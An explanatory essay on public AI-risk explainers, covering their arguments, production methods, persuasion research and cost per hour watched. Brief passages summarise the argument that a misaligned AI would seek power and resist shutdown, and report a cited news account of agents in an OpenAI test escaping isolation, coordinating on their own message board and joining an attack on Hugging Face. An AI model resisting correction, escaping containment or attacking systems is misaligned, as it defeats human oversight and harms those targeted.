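# Public explainers about AI risk and whether they change minds

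## What are AI risk explainers, and what are they meant to achieve?

An AI risk explainer is a video, film, article or talk that argues to people without technical training that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do humanity lasting harm. Its makers are mostly concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. They range from a single presenter talking to a camera to nonprofits that hire advertising agencies. Most of them think the danger is real, and nearly all want their audience to do something in response, such as write to a legislator or change careers. It is hard to establish whether audiences do, partly because the makers want different things and partly because of how researchers usually study persuasion.

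### The argument that most explainers carry

Robert Miles, a science communicator who has explained AI safety on YouTube since 2016, gave a plain version of the usual argument in a podcast interview, Byford and Miles's *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021). He starts by defining an agent as anything that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it. A thermostat just about qualifies, but a chess program is a better example, with checkmate as its goal and moves as its actions. AI companies are trying to build agents that act in the whole world, and the argument supposes that they may eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. At that point the choice of goal matters a great deal, because a system cleverer than its makers will probably achieve whatever goal it has.

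Nobody knows how to write down the right goal. If the goal is human happiness, Miles says, the happiest possible world may be one in which everybody lies on a heroin drip. Even a dull goal can go wrong. A very capable system whose only aim is accurate weather forecasts over the long run would do better with more sensors, so it would have reason to cover every patch of ground with them. It would also do better if unpredictable humans stopped disturbing the weather. Researchers use the word alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

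The last step is that a misaligned system would have reason to seek power and resist correction, even if it bore no one ill will, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system has been switched off. People might then lose control permanently. Miles argues that nobody can be confident of controlling a superintelligence, and that with stakes this high, people should want to be. He does not claim that control is impossible.

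Experts dispute all this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The computer scientist Cal Newport, interviewed for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), called the catastrophe warnings of AI company heads misleading. On the other side, more than 700 researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The claim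 that existing technology poses no imminent danger is about the present, while the argument above is mostly about systems that do not exist yet, so a person could consistently accept both.

People in the field often summarize their view as a single number called p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, whereas hardly anyone outside would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In a public explainer, the figure may therefore sound more alarming or more precise than the person who gave it intended.

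### From lectures to campaigns

The earliest of the well-known video explainers look like lectures. TheTVDB's *AI Safety* (2020), an entry in an online catalogue of series, dates a six-minute talk by Miles on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, to 3 February 2016. Miles also built up his own channel. He told Byford that he aimed it more at the general public than his podcast on new research, but the channel has always appealed most to people with some interest in computers.

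Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. CNN (2017) described it as a seven-minute horror story about palm-sized drones that find their victims by face recognition and kill them with explosives. The film launched in Geneva on 13 November 2017. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented it there at an event during a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons. The danger in the film comes from people who use obedient weapons, so it does not make the argument about misaligned goals. It belongs in the history of AI risk explainers because its makers dramatised a technical worry, showed it to diplomats as well as the public, and attached it to one political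 demand, a ban on autonomous weapons.

Animated explainers came next. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of the early 2020s, turns essays and stories from the AI safety community into narrated cartoons for a general online audience. It had by far the largest budget of the channels compared in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). Kurzgesagt, a Munich studio whose science cartoons have an audience of many millions, covered superintelligence in its 2024 video *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* The Kurzgesagt video matters because its viewers had mostly come to the channel for topics like black holes and the immune system, and had not gone looking for AI risk.

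In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a high-production video channel presented by Aric Floyd. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which a race between AI developers may end in human extinction. The makers wanted to reach people who knew neither them nor the subject, and thought a story would hold their attention better than an argument.

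The feature-length documentary *The AI Doc*, released in early 2026, centres on the worries of its director, Daniel Roher, who was becoming a father. *Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how Roher interviews people who fear extinction, then seeks reassurance from technology optimists. He then talks to critics of present-day harms such as deepfakes, and to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The film is for ordinary cinemagoers, and thezvi could not remember hearing the word "alignment" in it. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, explains in the film that people who build a highway over an anthill do not hate the ants. The film ends by urging viewers to call their representatives in Congress and seek an international treaty. By 2 April, Weiss-Blatt (2026) had attacked its choice of experts in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods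 And False Balance*.

A push to recruit other people to make the content began the same year. The Inquirer reported on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required experienced creators, including one who had previously made videos about romance novels, to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. In July, nearly 60 creators moved to Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp. The main rule, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, was that they got free lodging in return for one short video every day. The Inquirer reported that donors had mostly paid to persuade elite institutions for about ten years, so recruiting influencers was a change of strategy.

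The most recent example resembles an advertising campaign more than a lecture. Around 10 November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on advanced AI for over two decades, launched "Do not accept" with the agency Don't Panic. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) relays plans to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. The campaign's web page, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. It lists five terms that AI companies have supposedly signed the public up to, including that the companies do not understand how their systems work and that the technology "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can sign a refusal.

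The evidence available to explainers has also changed. In 2021 Miles spent part of his interview explaining why a prediction that sounds like science fiction may still come true. The 2026 campaign's first claim is that AI systems are already escaping control. It cites a news report that, during an OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay sealed off from one another and from the internet set up their own message board, and around 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Explainers can now cite events that older ones had to ask their audiences to imagine. Studies of older videos may therefore be weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of newer ones.

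### Four different hopes

Makers hope for at least four outcomes, and often for several at once.

One aim is for viewers to understand the argument well enough to state it, whether or not they agree with it. Hank Green, a science YouTuber who made a sponsored video with the campaign group ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he wanted his viewers to understand the technology better by hearing a variety of views. He leans towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who left Green's channel well informed and unworried would meet his goal but probably not ControlAI's.

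Another aim is to make people more concerned. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, speaks of a "massive awareness gap" between the public and people who follow the subject. MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising post that it planned to spend 2026 helping others who were "raising the alarm about superintelligence" to their own audiences. Concern has two parts that are easy to confuse in surveys. People can move towards a view, such as that AI might cause extinction, and they can come to think the issue is important compared with other issues, which is called salience. Someone may agree with everything in an explainer and still vote based on food prices. According to the Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

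Explainers are also meant to create political pressure. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* argues that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. This is the reason for the call to action, the step that an explainer asks its audience to take. On its page for volunteers, MIRI asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington that will go ahead only if 100,000 others also pledge. ControlAI reports that more than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign, and credits this in part to thousands of messages from the public. That may well be right, but the group has also briefed over 300 lawmakers in four countries, and nobody can tell from the total how many would have signed up after a briefing alone. The content's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened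 and what would have happened without it, is therefore unknown.

Finally, explainers meant to recruit people into the field need only a few viewers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects on risks to humanity's future, gave Miles $60,000 in 2020. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020), the fund manager Oliver Habryka approved of Miles's aim of interesting future researchers rather than simply reaching the largest possible audience. Manifold, advertising a fellowship for video makers, credits Miles with having "inspired dozens of career changes". However, Habryka put at least a 5% probability on growth in the field being harmful at the time, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make the field harder to coordinate.

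These hopes call for different audiences. Makers who want to recruit researchers would rather reach a few thousand computer science students than a million casual viewers. Frightening a legislature requires reaching large numbers of voters, even if they can't define alignment. The arguments over "Do not accept" are partly about this difference. The LessWrong poster rcc complained that the film never links superintelligence to extinction and so will not convince a newcomer. Other users replied that plenty of explanations already exist, and that many people respond better to an emotional appeal with the reasons supplied later. Both could be correct, because the complaint is about understanding and the replies are mostly about concern.

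So evidence for one outcome is not evidence for another. A quiz after a video can show that people understood the argument, but not whether they found it convincing. A survey can detect a rise in worry among people who will never write a letter. View counts don't measure any of these outcomes. Martin Percy, who makes the case for interactive video, objects in a comment that YouTube measures exposure rather than effectiveness. Some people surely understand the argument first, then worry, then act. But others sign a petition because a friend did, or understand the argument and reject it, so a gain in an early outcome doesn't guarantee a gain in a later one. Researchers have to measure how many people respond in each way.

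### Why the design of a study matters

The cheapest way to test an explainer is a pre-post study, which asks people the same questions before and after they see it, usually with no comparison group. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to see either the explainer or something else. An invented example shows how much the choice of design can matter.

Suppose that 1,000 people say whether they think AI might cause human extinction, watch a film about AI risk, and answer the same question two weeks later. The share who say yes rises from 30% to 45%, so a pre-post study would report a gain of 15 percentage points. Now suppose that the researchers had recruited 2,000 people and randomly assigned about half to watch the AI film and the rest to watch a film about coral reefs. The share rises from 30% to 45% in the AI group again, and from 30% to 38% in the coral group. The reef film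 would not have caused that 8-point rise, so it must come from something that affected both groups, such as a big news story or thinking about the question after first answering it. The AI film accounts for the remaining 7 points, less than half of the gain in the pre-post study.

$$(45 - 30) - (38 - 30) = 7$$

Sample size also matters. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, so a 7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the margin is closer to 14 points, and the same result would be compatible with no effect.

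A big news story could realistically break between the two surveys of a pre-post study. Fortune (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, passed 100 million views within days. A comparable resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Any pre-post study with one survey before Coxon's post and one after it would have included the post's effect on opinions in its estimate of the explainer's effect.

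Asking both sets of questions in one sitting mostly removes the influence of news, but it makes another problem worse. People who answer ten questions about the dangers of AI, watch a film on the subject and then answer the same questions again can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and some will change their answers to match. This change is called a demand effect. Random assignment does not remove it, because only the group that saw the AI film has much to guess from. If the demand effect accounted for 3 of the 7 points in the example, the film's true effect would be 4 points, and researchers could not discover this by comparing the two groups. They can reduce the problem by hiding the AI questions among questions on other subjects, by asking again weeks later in what looks like an unrelated survey, or by counting something that takes effort, such as letters people actually send.

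Even a good experiment doesn't fully show how a film affects its real audience. Participants watch it because somebody assigned it to them, often for pay. YouTube viewers choose to click on a video, and may be more curious than the participants, more worried to begin with, or already convinced.

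## How is the argument turned into a video, and does video persuade better than text?

YouTube viewers choose what to click on and can leave at any time, and makers of long explainers plan for both. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, has described its methods in some detail. Its first long video, on the *AI 2027* scenario, took roughly nine weeks to produce, and its second, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, took roughly eleven. Writing and editing took most of that time, and filming took only two or three days.

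### From topic to thumbnail

The team keeps a list of dozens of possible topics, along with papers and odd facts it wants to mention, and looks for stories that can help explain technical points. In July 2025 Grok, until then a fairly neutral commentator, began posting sexually harassing and pro-Nazi messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". In 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, which announced the second video, the team describes the episode as an excuse to talk about loss of control, concentration of power, jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and the race between AI companies.

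The choice of story largely determines which parts of the argument viewers hear. Grok misbehaved because its developer had accidentally given it the wrong instructions, which were surprisingly close to the intended ones. The incident is a good example of a company failing to control what its product says, but it doesn't show a machine pursuing a goal of its own, which is the part of the argument that leads to extinction. After two popular videos, 80,000 Hours admitted that its team had been "circling around the central message". In 2026, the team adapted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, for its third video because it wanted to go through at least one whole argument for existential risk.

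Scripting takes three to four weeks and limits the channel's output more than any other step. A script needs research, an opening that hooks people, a storyline, and technical material that the writers can weave in or put in sidebars. The team guessed that 35 to 40 minutes was a good length. At a normal speaking pace that is 5,000 to 6,000 words, about as long as a long magazine article, so the writers trimmed parts of the Grok story and left out, in their own words, "a million points and counterarguments". Order matters too, because most of the audience will miss a caveat in the last few minutes. The average view of the first video covered 29% of it, so at most 29% of views can have run from start to finish.

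Kurzgesagt, the Munich animation studio, goes through about a dozen drafts, consults experts and publishes a list of sources for each video. The studio says in *Our video process* that it wants to leave viewers with new insights "without them really noticing". That aim is appealing in a video about mitochondria but a bit uncomfortable in one that makes a disputed claim about human extinction, because people can't easily object to an argument they haven't noticed.

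At AI in Context, colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on drafts, and the advisers sign off before launch. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, advised on the third video. People like him will catch wrong claims about how AI systems work, but they already know the argument, so they can't easily tell where a newcomer would get lost. One commenter thought the third video too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested the script on one. Another couldn't follow how the fictional AI beats its competitors, or why it then wipes people out. The channel Rational Animations was made to spread the ideas of two overlapping communities, the rationalists, who try to reason better, and the effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. A commenter on its launch post, *Introducing Rational Animations* (2021) by the channel's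 pseudonymous founder, Writer, suggested what seems like the right remedy, which is to get honest feedback on scripts from members of both communities and from people who belong to neither.

The team rents a studio and hires a professional crew for the shoot. Phoebe Brooks, the director and editor, came from film, and the presenter, Aric Floyd, used to act. The cinematic look was partly luck, as the team had expected to make something plainer. Good lighting may well make the presenter seem more credible, though it adds nothing to the argument. Filming also makes the script harder to change. The writers were still revising the first two scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover. The team records interviews separately, and can use them to show a disagreement without having to settle it. For the third video, Floyd talked to Soares for five hours and also interviewed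 people with a range of views on the book, including Bill Foster, a sitting congressman, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump.

Editing takes about four and a half weeks. A single round can produce over 200 comments, some about a cut that feels too fast and others about whether to refilm a whole section. The editor decides which minutes of a five-hour interview to keep and how long viewers have to think about one claim before the next.

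80,000 Hours reports making dozens of thumbnails for each video, mostly after launch. A thumbnail is the still picture that represents a video in YouTube's listings. YouTube shows competing versions to different viewers, and the results usually settle after about six hours. The team believes that at least two of its three winning thumbnails did not exist on launch day. It finds winners hard to predict, and the one time it tested thumbnails with paid advertisements before launch, the results didn't match. Big text does well and graphs do surprisingly well, while the presenter's face helps only sometimes. The choice of thumbnail affects who hears the argument. People who scroll past see only the title and picture, so the first video's title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, gives them its conclusion without the reasons.

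### Animation, a presenter or a dramatised scenario

Animators can show things that nobody can film, which is useful when the subject is a machine that doesn't exist yet. Kurzgesagt's illustrators look for a visual metaphor for each scene and draw characters that viewers can sympathise with, and its composers write a new soundtrack for every video. The studio estimates that a video takes 1,200 hours to make, a figure quoted in the title of a kottke.org blog post, *How to Make a Kurzgesagt Video (in Just 1200 Hours)*.

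Animators can also use an existing text unchanged. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, from Rational Animations, is a word-for-word reading of a parable by Yudkowsky about creatures who care above all about the right number of pebbles in a heap. Watching it is still different from reading it. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, a paper that introduces a collection of clips for research on moral judgement, explains that readers fill in the blanks of a text from their own imagination, whereas a video supplies concrete details. An animator has to decide what a superintelligence looks like, and if it is a robot with red eyes, some viewers will probably conclude that the danger is angry robots, which is roughly the opposite of the argument.

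A presenter gives viewers somebody to like. In *electroswing's Shortform*, a forum user urged Rational Animations to settle on one face or voice, arguing that popular educational channels often take off when viewers connect with a person. *More than scientists*, a 2025 study of climate videos, offers some evidence for this. Characteristics of the speaker accounted for over 21% of the variation in how motivated a viewer felt from one video to another, while measures of the wording, such as length and focus on the future, accounted for only 3%. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Word counts are a crude measure of an argument, so the 3% probably understates the importance of content. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes that viewers respond mainly to the reasons a speaker gives.

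A presenter can also be technical without losing the audience. Robert Miles told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2021 that people overestimate how much they have to simplify, and the host was amazed that some of his videos on technical AI safety had close to a million views. Miles also said that donations and a grant meant he didn't have to chase views, so his experience may not apply to channels that do.

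The case for a dramatised scenario is mostly about trust. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the channel's 2025 launch post, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd suggest that a video called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" might rely more on viewers already trusting its makers than a story does. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that viewers have to take a story's specific predictions on the teller's word, but have something to check when someone sets out an abstract model with its assumptions and the alternatives.

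I think both are right, about different kinds of trust.

The channel's millions of views show it was right that people need little trust to start watching a story. But people may need a good deal of trust to believe the story afterwards, and view counts don't show whether they accepted the forecast.

A related objection appears in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post which warns that a chain of events can seem probable, or even inevitable, just because it makes a coherent story. The arithmetic is unkind to long stories. Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each is 90% likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is only about 35%:

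$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

This doesn't make the outcome unlikely, because other routes may lead to it, and the general argument for existential risk doesn't depend on any one route. But viewers who see only the story can't tell which details matter and which the writers could have changed. The third AI in Context video includes a scenario, the full argument and several interviewees who disagree about it. That seems like a sensible response, even if the video lost some viewers.

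### Video against text

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* had already read *AI 2027* and said they felt more emotion watching the video. Many explainer makers believe video is generally more powerful than text. Researchers have tested this on other subjects and found a smaller advantage than most people would guess.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing. They asked participants who watched or read the message whether the events in it had really happened, for example whether Bernie Sanders had said that public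 college should be free. They asked everyone whether they agreed with the message, such as that public college should be free.

The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 would move someone with the median opinion past about 4% of other people.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
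| Belief that the events happened | Video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message | Transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share | Video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Importance of the topic | Video against transcript | 0.04 | Not measured |

Video clearly helped people believe that something had happened, but did much less to make them agree with the message. Adding the two gaps for agreement gives a video effect of about 0.15 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips. A transcript alone had about half that effect. Video affected salience little more than text did.

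The gain in belief may be of limited use to AI explainers because it concerns whether the events on screen took place. It could help with footage of Grok's posts or an interview with a worried researcher, but *AI 2027* is fiction about the future, so no footage of its events can exist. The clips were also short, whereas a 40-minute video has time to build an argument or an attachment to the presenter. On the other hand, transcripts are dull to read, and Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a well-written article might do better, which would shrink video's advantage further.

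Their design showed every participant a message, so it could not measure whether more people would choose to watch a video than to read an article, which is potentially a large advantage. Wittenberg later investigated whether video persuades mainly because it captures and holds attention, according to MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. In an invented example, if 300 people in 1,000 would play a video and only 100 would read an equally persuasive article, the video would change about three times as many minds. That would be a good reason to make videos, even though the video would be no more persuasive to each person who saw it.

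A more recent experiment comes closer to a dramatised scenario. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether AI-generated video would improve survey experiments on foreign policy. It compared video with a long text illustrated with AI-generated images, the same text without images, and the short written scenario, or vignette, usually used in such surveys. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data, and they expected video to perform best. But its effects on emotions and policy preferences were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text, and marginally weaker than those of the illustrated text. All three long versions outperformed the vignette on every measure except attentiveness.

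This suggests that detail matters more than video, at least for people who have agreed to take a survey. The study may have missed a small difference between video and text, and AI-generated footage may be less engaging than Floyd on a well-lit set. Still, the result is somewhat encouraging for makers who can afford only an illustrated article.

Results from health education favour video slightly more. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a 2015 randomised trial of an obesity prevention programme for Dutch adults, tested each version against a control group. People given either version ate fewer calories than the control group, but only those given the video version ended up with a lower body mass index. Neither group exercised more. The researchers concluded that video did better, and participants also rated it higher. However, the difference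 between the two versions may be small even though only video had a detectable effect on body mass index, so the trial is weaker evidence for video than that conclusion suggests. The researchers had expected video to help people with less education most, but found no sign of this. The results also may not apply to AI risk, since advice about one's own weight is very different from an argument about the future of humanity.

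Interviews about medical consent suggest why people might like animated explanations. In *Comparing Attitudes Toward Different Consent Mediums*, participants praised the video's voice, the movement that matched the words, and the low effort of watching. Two said that a human voice gave them confidence in the process. Others disliked the pacing or found rewinding a nuisance. One liked having to watch the whole video because it meant taking in everything, but YouTube viewers don't have to watch it all. These are opinions about the format, and people who like a video haven't necessarily learned more from it.

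None of these experiments is about AI risk, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has compared videos and articles on that subject.

### Stories against facts

Makers who choose a story usually hope that the emotion it evokes will lead people to act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with climate change. They randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report about the year 2050, an AI-written letter from a stranger living in that year, or a similar letter from their own child in that year. Each version described one future in which society had acted on climate change and another in which it had not. The parents then said how much they supported a package of climate policies and could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

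Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, the estimated differences from the factual report were −0.01 for the stranger's letter and −0.05 for the child's, each with a margin of error of about 0.2. Donations were 3 or 4 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's.

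The researchers analysed only the parents who had opened both futures, 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed the other checks. That left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so the groups may no longer have been alike. Perhaps the parents who stuck with the letters were keener than average, which would tend to make the letters look more effective, but the letters still had no detectable effect on policy support.

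The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is tentative. It may be relevant to AI explainers because *AI 2027* also has two endings, and the better one involves an unprecedented concentration of power. One commenter on the AI in Context launch worried that the video would leave young viewers feeling powerless. The team tried to make the next steps clearer in its third video.

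Health research shows a similar pattern. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a 2023 review, found mixed results for storytelling. In one of the studies it covers, stories about influenza changed how people saw the threat more than plain information did, but had no greater effect on whether people felt able to do something about it, what they intended to do, or what they did.

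A story can be more effective when it is about the reader. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy change or disaster would affect their own lives. Neither of their two experiments tested attitudes to AI risk. One was about cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites (894 participants). The researchers compared the co-written stories with an expert-written story on the same issue, and with stories co-written on an irrelevant topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

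In both experiments, writing about the risk made it feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes varied more. Support for satellite security was 0.54 higher than with the expert's story and 0.67 higher than with the irrelevant writing, both large effects for this kind of research. For science funding, the differences were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could easily be chance. The plot may explain part of the gap with the expert's story. In the funding experiment, participants imagined a 14-month wait for a specialist, while the expert's story was about a girl whom doctors had cured of cancer.

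Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected bigger effects on satellite security because it divides people less. Participants who knew less about the issue also tended to respond more, most clearly in how close the risk felt. If the same holds for AI, changing minds with an explainer may have been easier in 2016, when few viewers had heard the argument, than in late 2026, when many have already taken a position. Watching Floyd describe somebody else's future is also more passive than spending six minutes writing about one's own.

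## How many people do explainers reach, and at what cost?

AI in Context expected its first long video, on the *AI 2027* scenario, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By late December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the Grok video, released three months after the first, had 2.7 million. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views. These figures don't show how many people watched, because they count repeat views. Hank Green, for example, liked the Grok video so much that he told his followers to watch it a second time so that YouTube would recommend it more widely.

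### What an hour of attention costs

The *AI 2027* video cost about $50,000 in cash plus 450 hours of staff time, which the team valued at enough to bring the total to about $160,000. The Grok video came to about $174,000, mainly because studios and crews are expensive in the San Francisco Bay Area. By December, people had watched the *AI 2027* video for 1.4 million hours and the Grok video for 419,000. The cost per hour of watching is then:

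$$\frac{160{,}000}{1{,}400{,}000} \approx \$0.11 \qquad \frac{174{,}000}{419{,}000} \approx \$0.42$$

The team published a cost of $0.39 per hour watched for the Grok video, which doesn't quite match its own totals. The watch time has a bigger discrepancy. The average view supposedly covered 35% of the video, or about 13.5 minutes. At that length, 2.7 million views would total about 607,000 hours and cost $0.29 per hour. The difference between 29 and 42 cents an hour hardly matters, but the second digit of these figures isn't very reliable.

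The value of staff time is also a guess. The team's totals imply a rate of about $244 an hour, and the team assumed, without asking anybody, that the Grok video took as many hours as the earlier one. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, give a lower total of $126,000 for the *AI 2027* video, because the presenter, Aric Floyd, told them that staff time came to about $75,000. Neither total includes the cost of building the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which announced the video to 500,000 people. The newsletter can't explain most of the views, though, since people became more likely to click on the video as YouTube began showing it to strangers.

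The team guesses that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour spent on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely to be the people the charity wants to reach, and they are probably paying less attention, although most would never have found the website themselves. With this discount, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between $0.34 and $34 for the *AI 2027* video, and between $1.25 and $125 for the Grok video. The team says that even the least favourable figure is at the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worth paying. But the hundredfold range shows that these estimates are very uncertain, and the team acknowledges that it has no good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently afterwards.

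All these figures describe videos that succeeded. If the *AI 2027* video had drawn 50,000 views of the same average length, the top of the team's forecast, an hour of viewing would have cost about $20. At 15,000 views it would have cost about $68. Plenty of channels do worse than that forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while two videos that the group sponsored on other people's channels got 1.6 million and 1.8 million. ControlAI presumably had the same message in both places, but its own channel lacked an audience, and it could reach one by paying other channels.

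Viewer minutes per dollar are useful for comparing videos with other ways of getting attention. A viewer minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. Two of the comparisons in the table come from comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post. One commenter estimated the figure for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, by assuming that the average viewer watched a third of it and that its $20,000 prize covered the cost. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated the figure for his group's newspaper and magazine articles by assuming that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. He based the number of readers mostly on circulation and thinks that number may be too high, which seems right, since hardly anyone reads every article in a newspaper.

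| What the money pays for | Minutes of attention per dollar |
|---|---|
| The *AI 2027* video | 525 |
| Existential Risk Observatory articles | 254 |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 |
| The Grok video | 144 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Showing an existing video as a YouTube advertisement | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The bottom three rows leave out the cost of making the video, which makes advertising look cheaper than it is, but advertising is still far less cost-effective. A successful explainer is cheap because YouTube distributes it for free once enough people choose to watch.

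### A formula for comparing channels

A minute watched by a legislator is presumably worth more than a minute watched by somebody who is half asleep. Abramovitch and Chen tried to allow for this with the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM), loosely modelled on the units that health economists use to compare treatments:

$$\text{QAVM} = V \times L \times w \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

*V* is the number of views, *L* is the length of the video in minutes, and *w* is the share of it that the average viewer watches. Multiplying them gives the viewer minutes. The other three factors are judgements.

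- *Q<sub>a</sub>* is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10. A video watched only by the president of the United States might score a billion.
- *Q<sub>f</sub>* is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well it comes across and how much it matters. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. Someone who would give up two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles would score the other video at 0.5.
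- *Q<sub>m</sub>* runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how much the person doing the scoring agrees with the message. If that person most wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, a video calling for a pause gets 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1.

Each channel's score is the total divided by the cost. For Miles's channel, the post estimated a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, and 31.6 million viewer minutes, assuming that the average viewer watched a third of each video. It scored his audience at 12. His fidelity score is 1 because his videos are the standard. His overall quality score is 12, so his message must also have scored 1.

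$$\frac{31{,}600{,}000 \times 12 \times 1 \times 1}{\$1{,}000{,}000} \approx 379 \text{ QAVM per dollar}$$

Abramovitch and Chen say that good channels get roughly 150 to 300, so Miles is above the usual range. They gave the audience of Rational Animations a 4. If Miles's audience also scored 4, his total would fall to 126, below the range, and with a score of 1 it would fall to 32. Changing the audience score alone would therefore move Miles from one of the best uses of a donor's money to one of the worst, even with the same videos and viewers.

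The 12 comes from an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Four worked in AI safety, and he met most of the others at a venue in San Francisco and a weekly social event. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. That is a decent reason to score Miles's audience highly if the aim is to recruit researchers, but a poor one if the aim is to get voters to put pressure on their representatives, because a student who watches Computerphile has only one vote. Michaël Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok and runs a podcast, added that people may think of Miles first because he had almost no competition for years. Abramovitch replied that 12 was more likely too low than too high. He pointed out that the average American earns about seven times the world average, so income alone would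 justify a 7. He also admitted that income isn't quite what he means, since he would rather reach a poor computer science student than a mid-level property developer.

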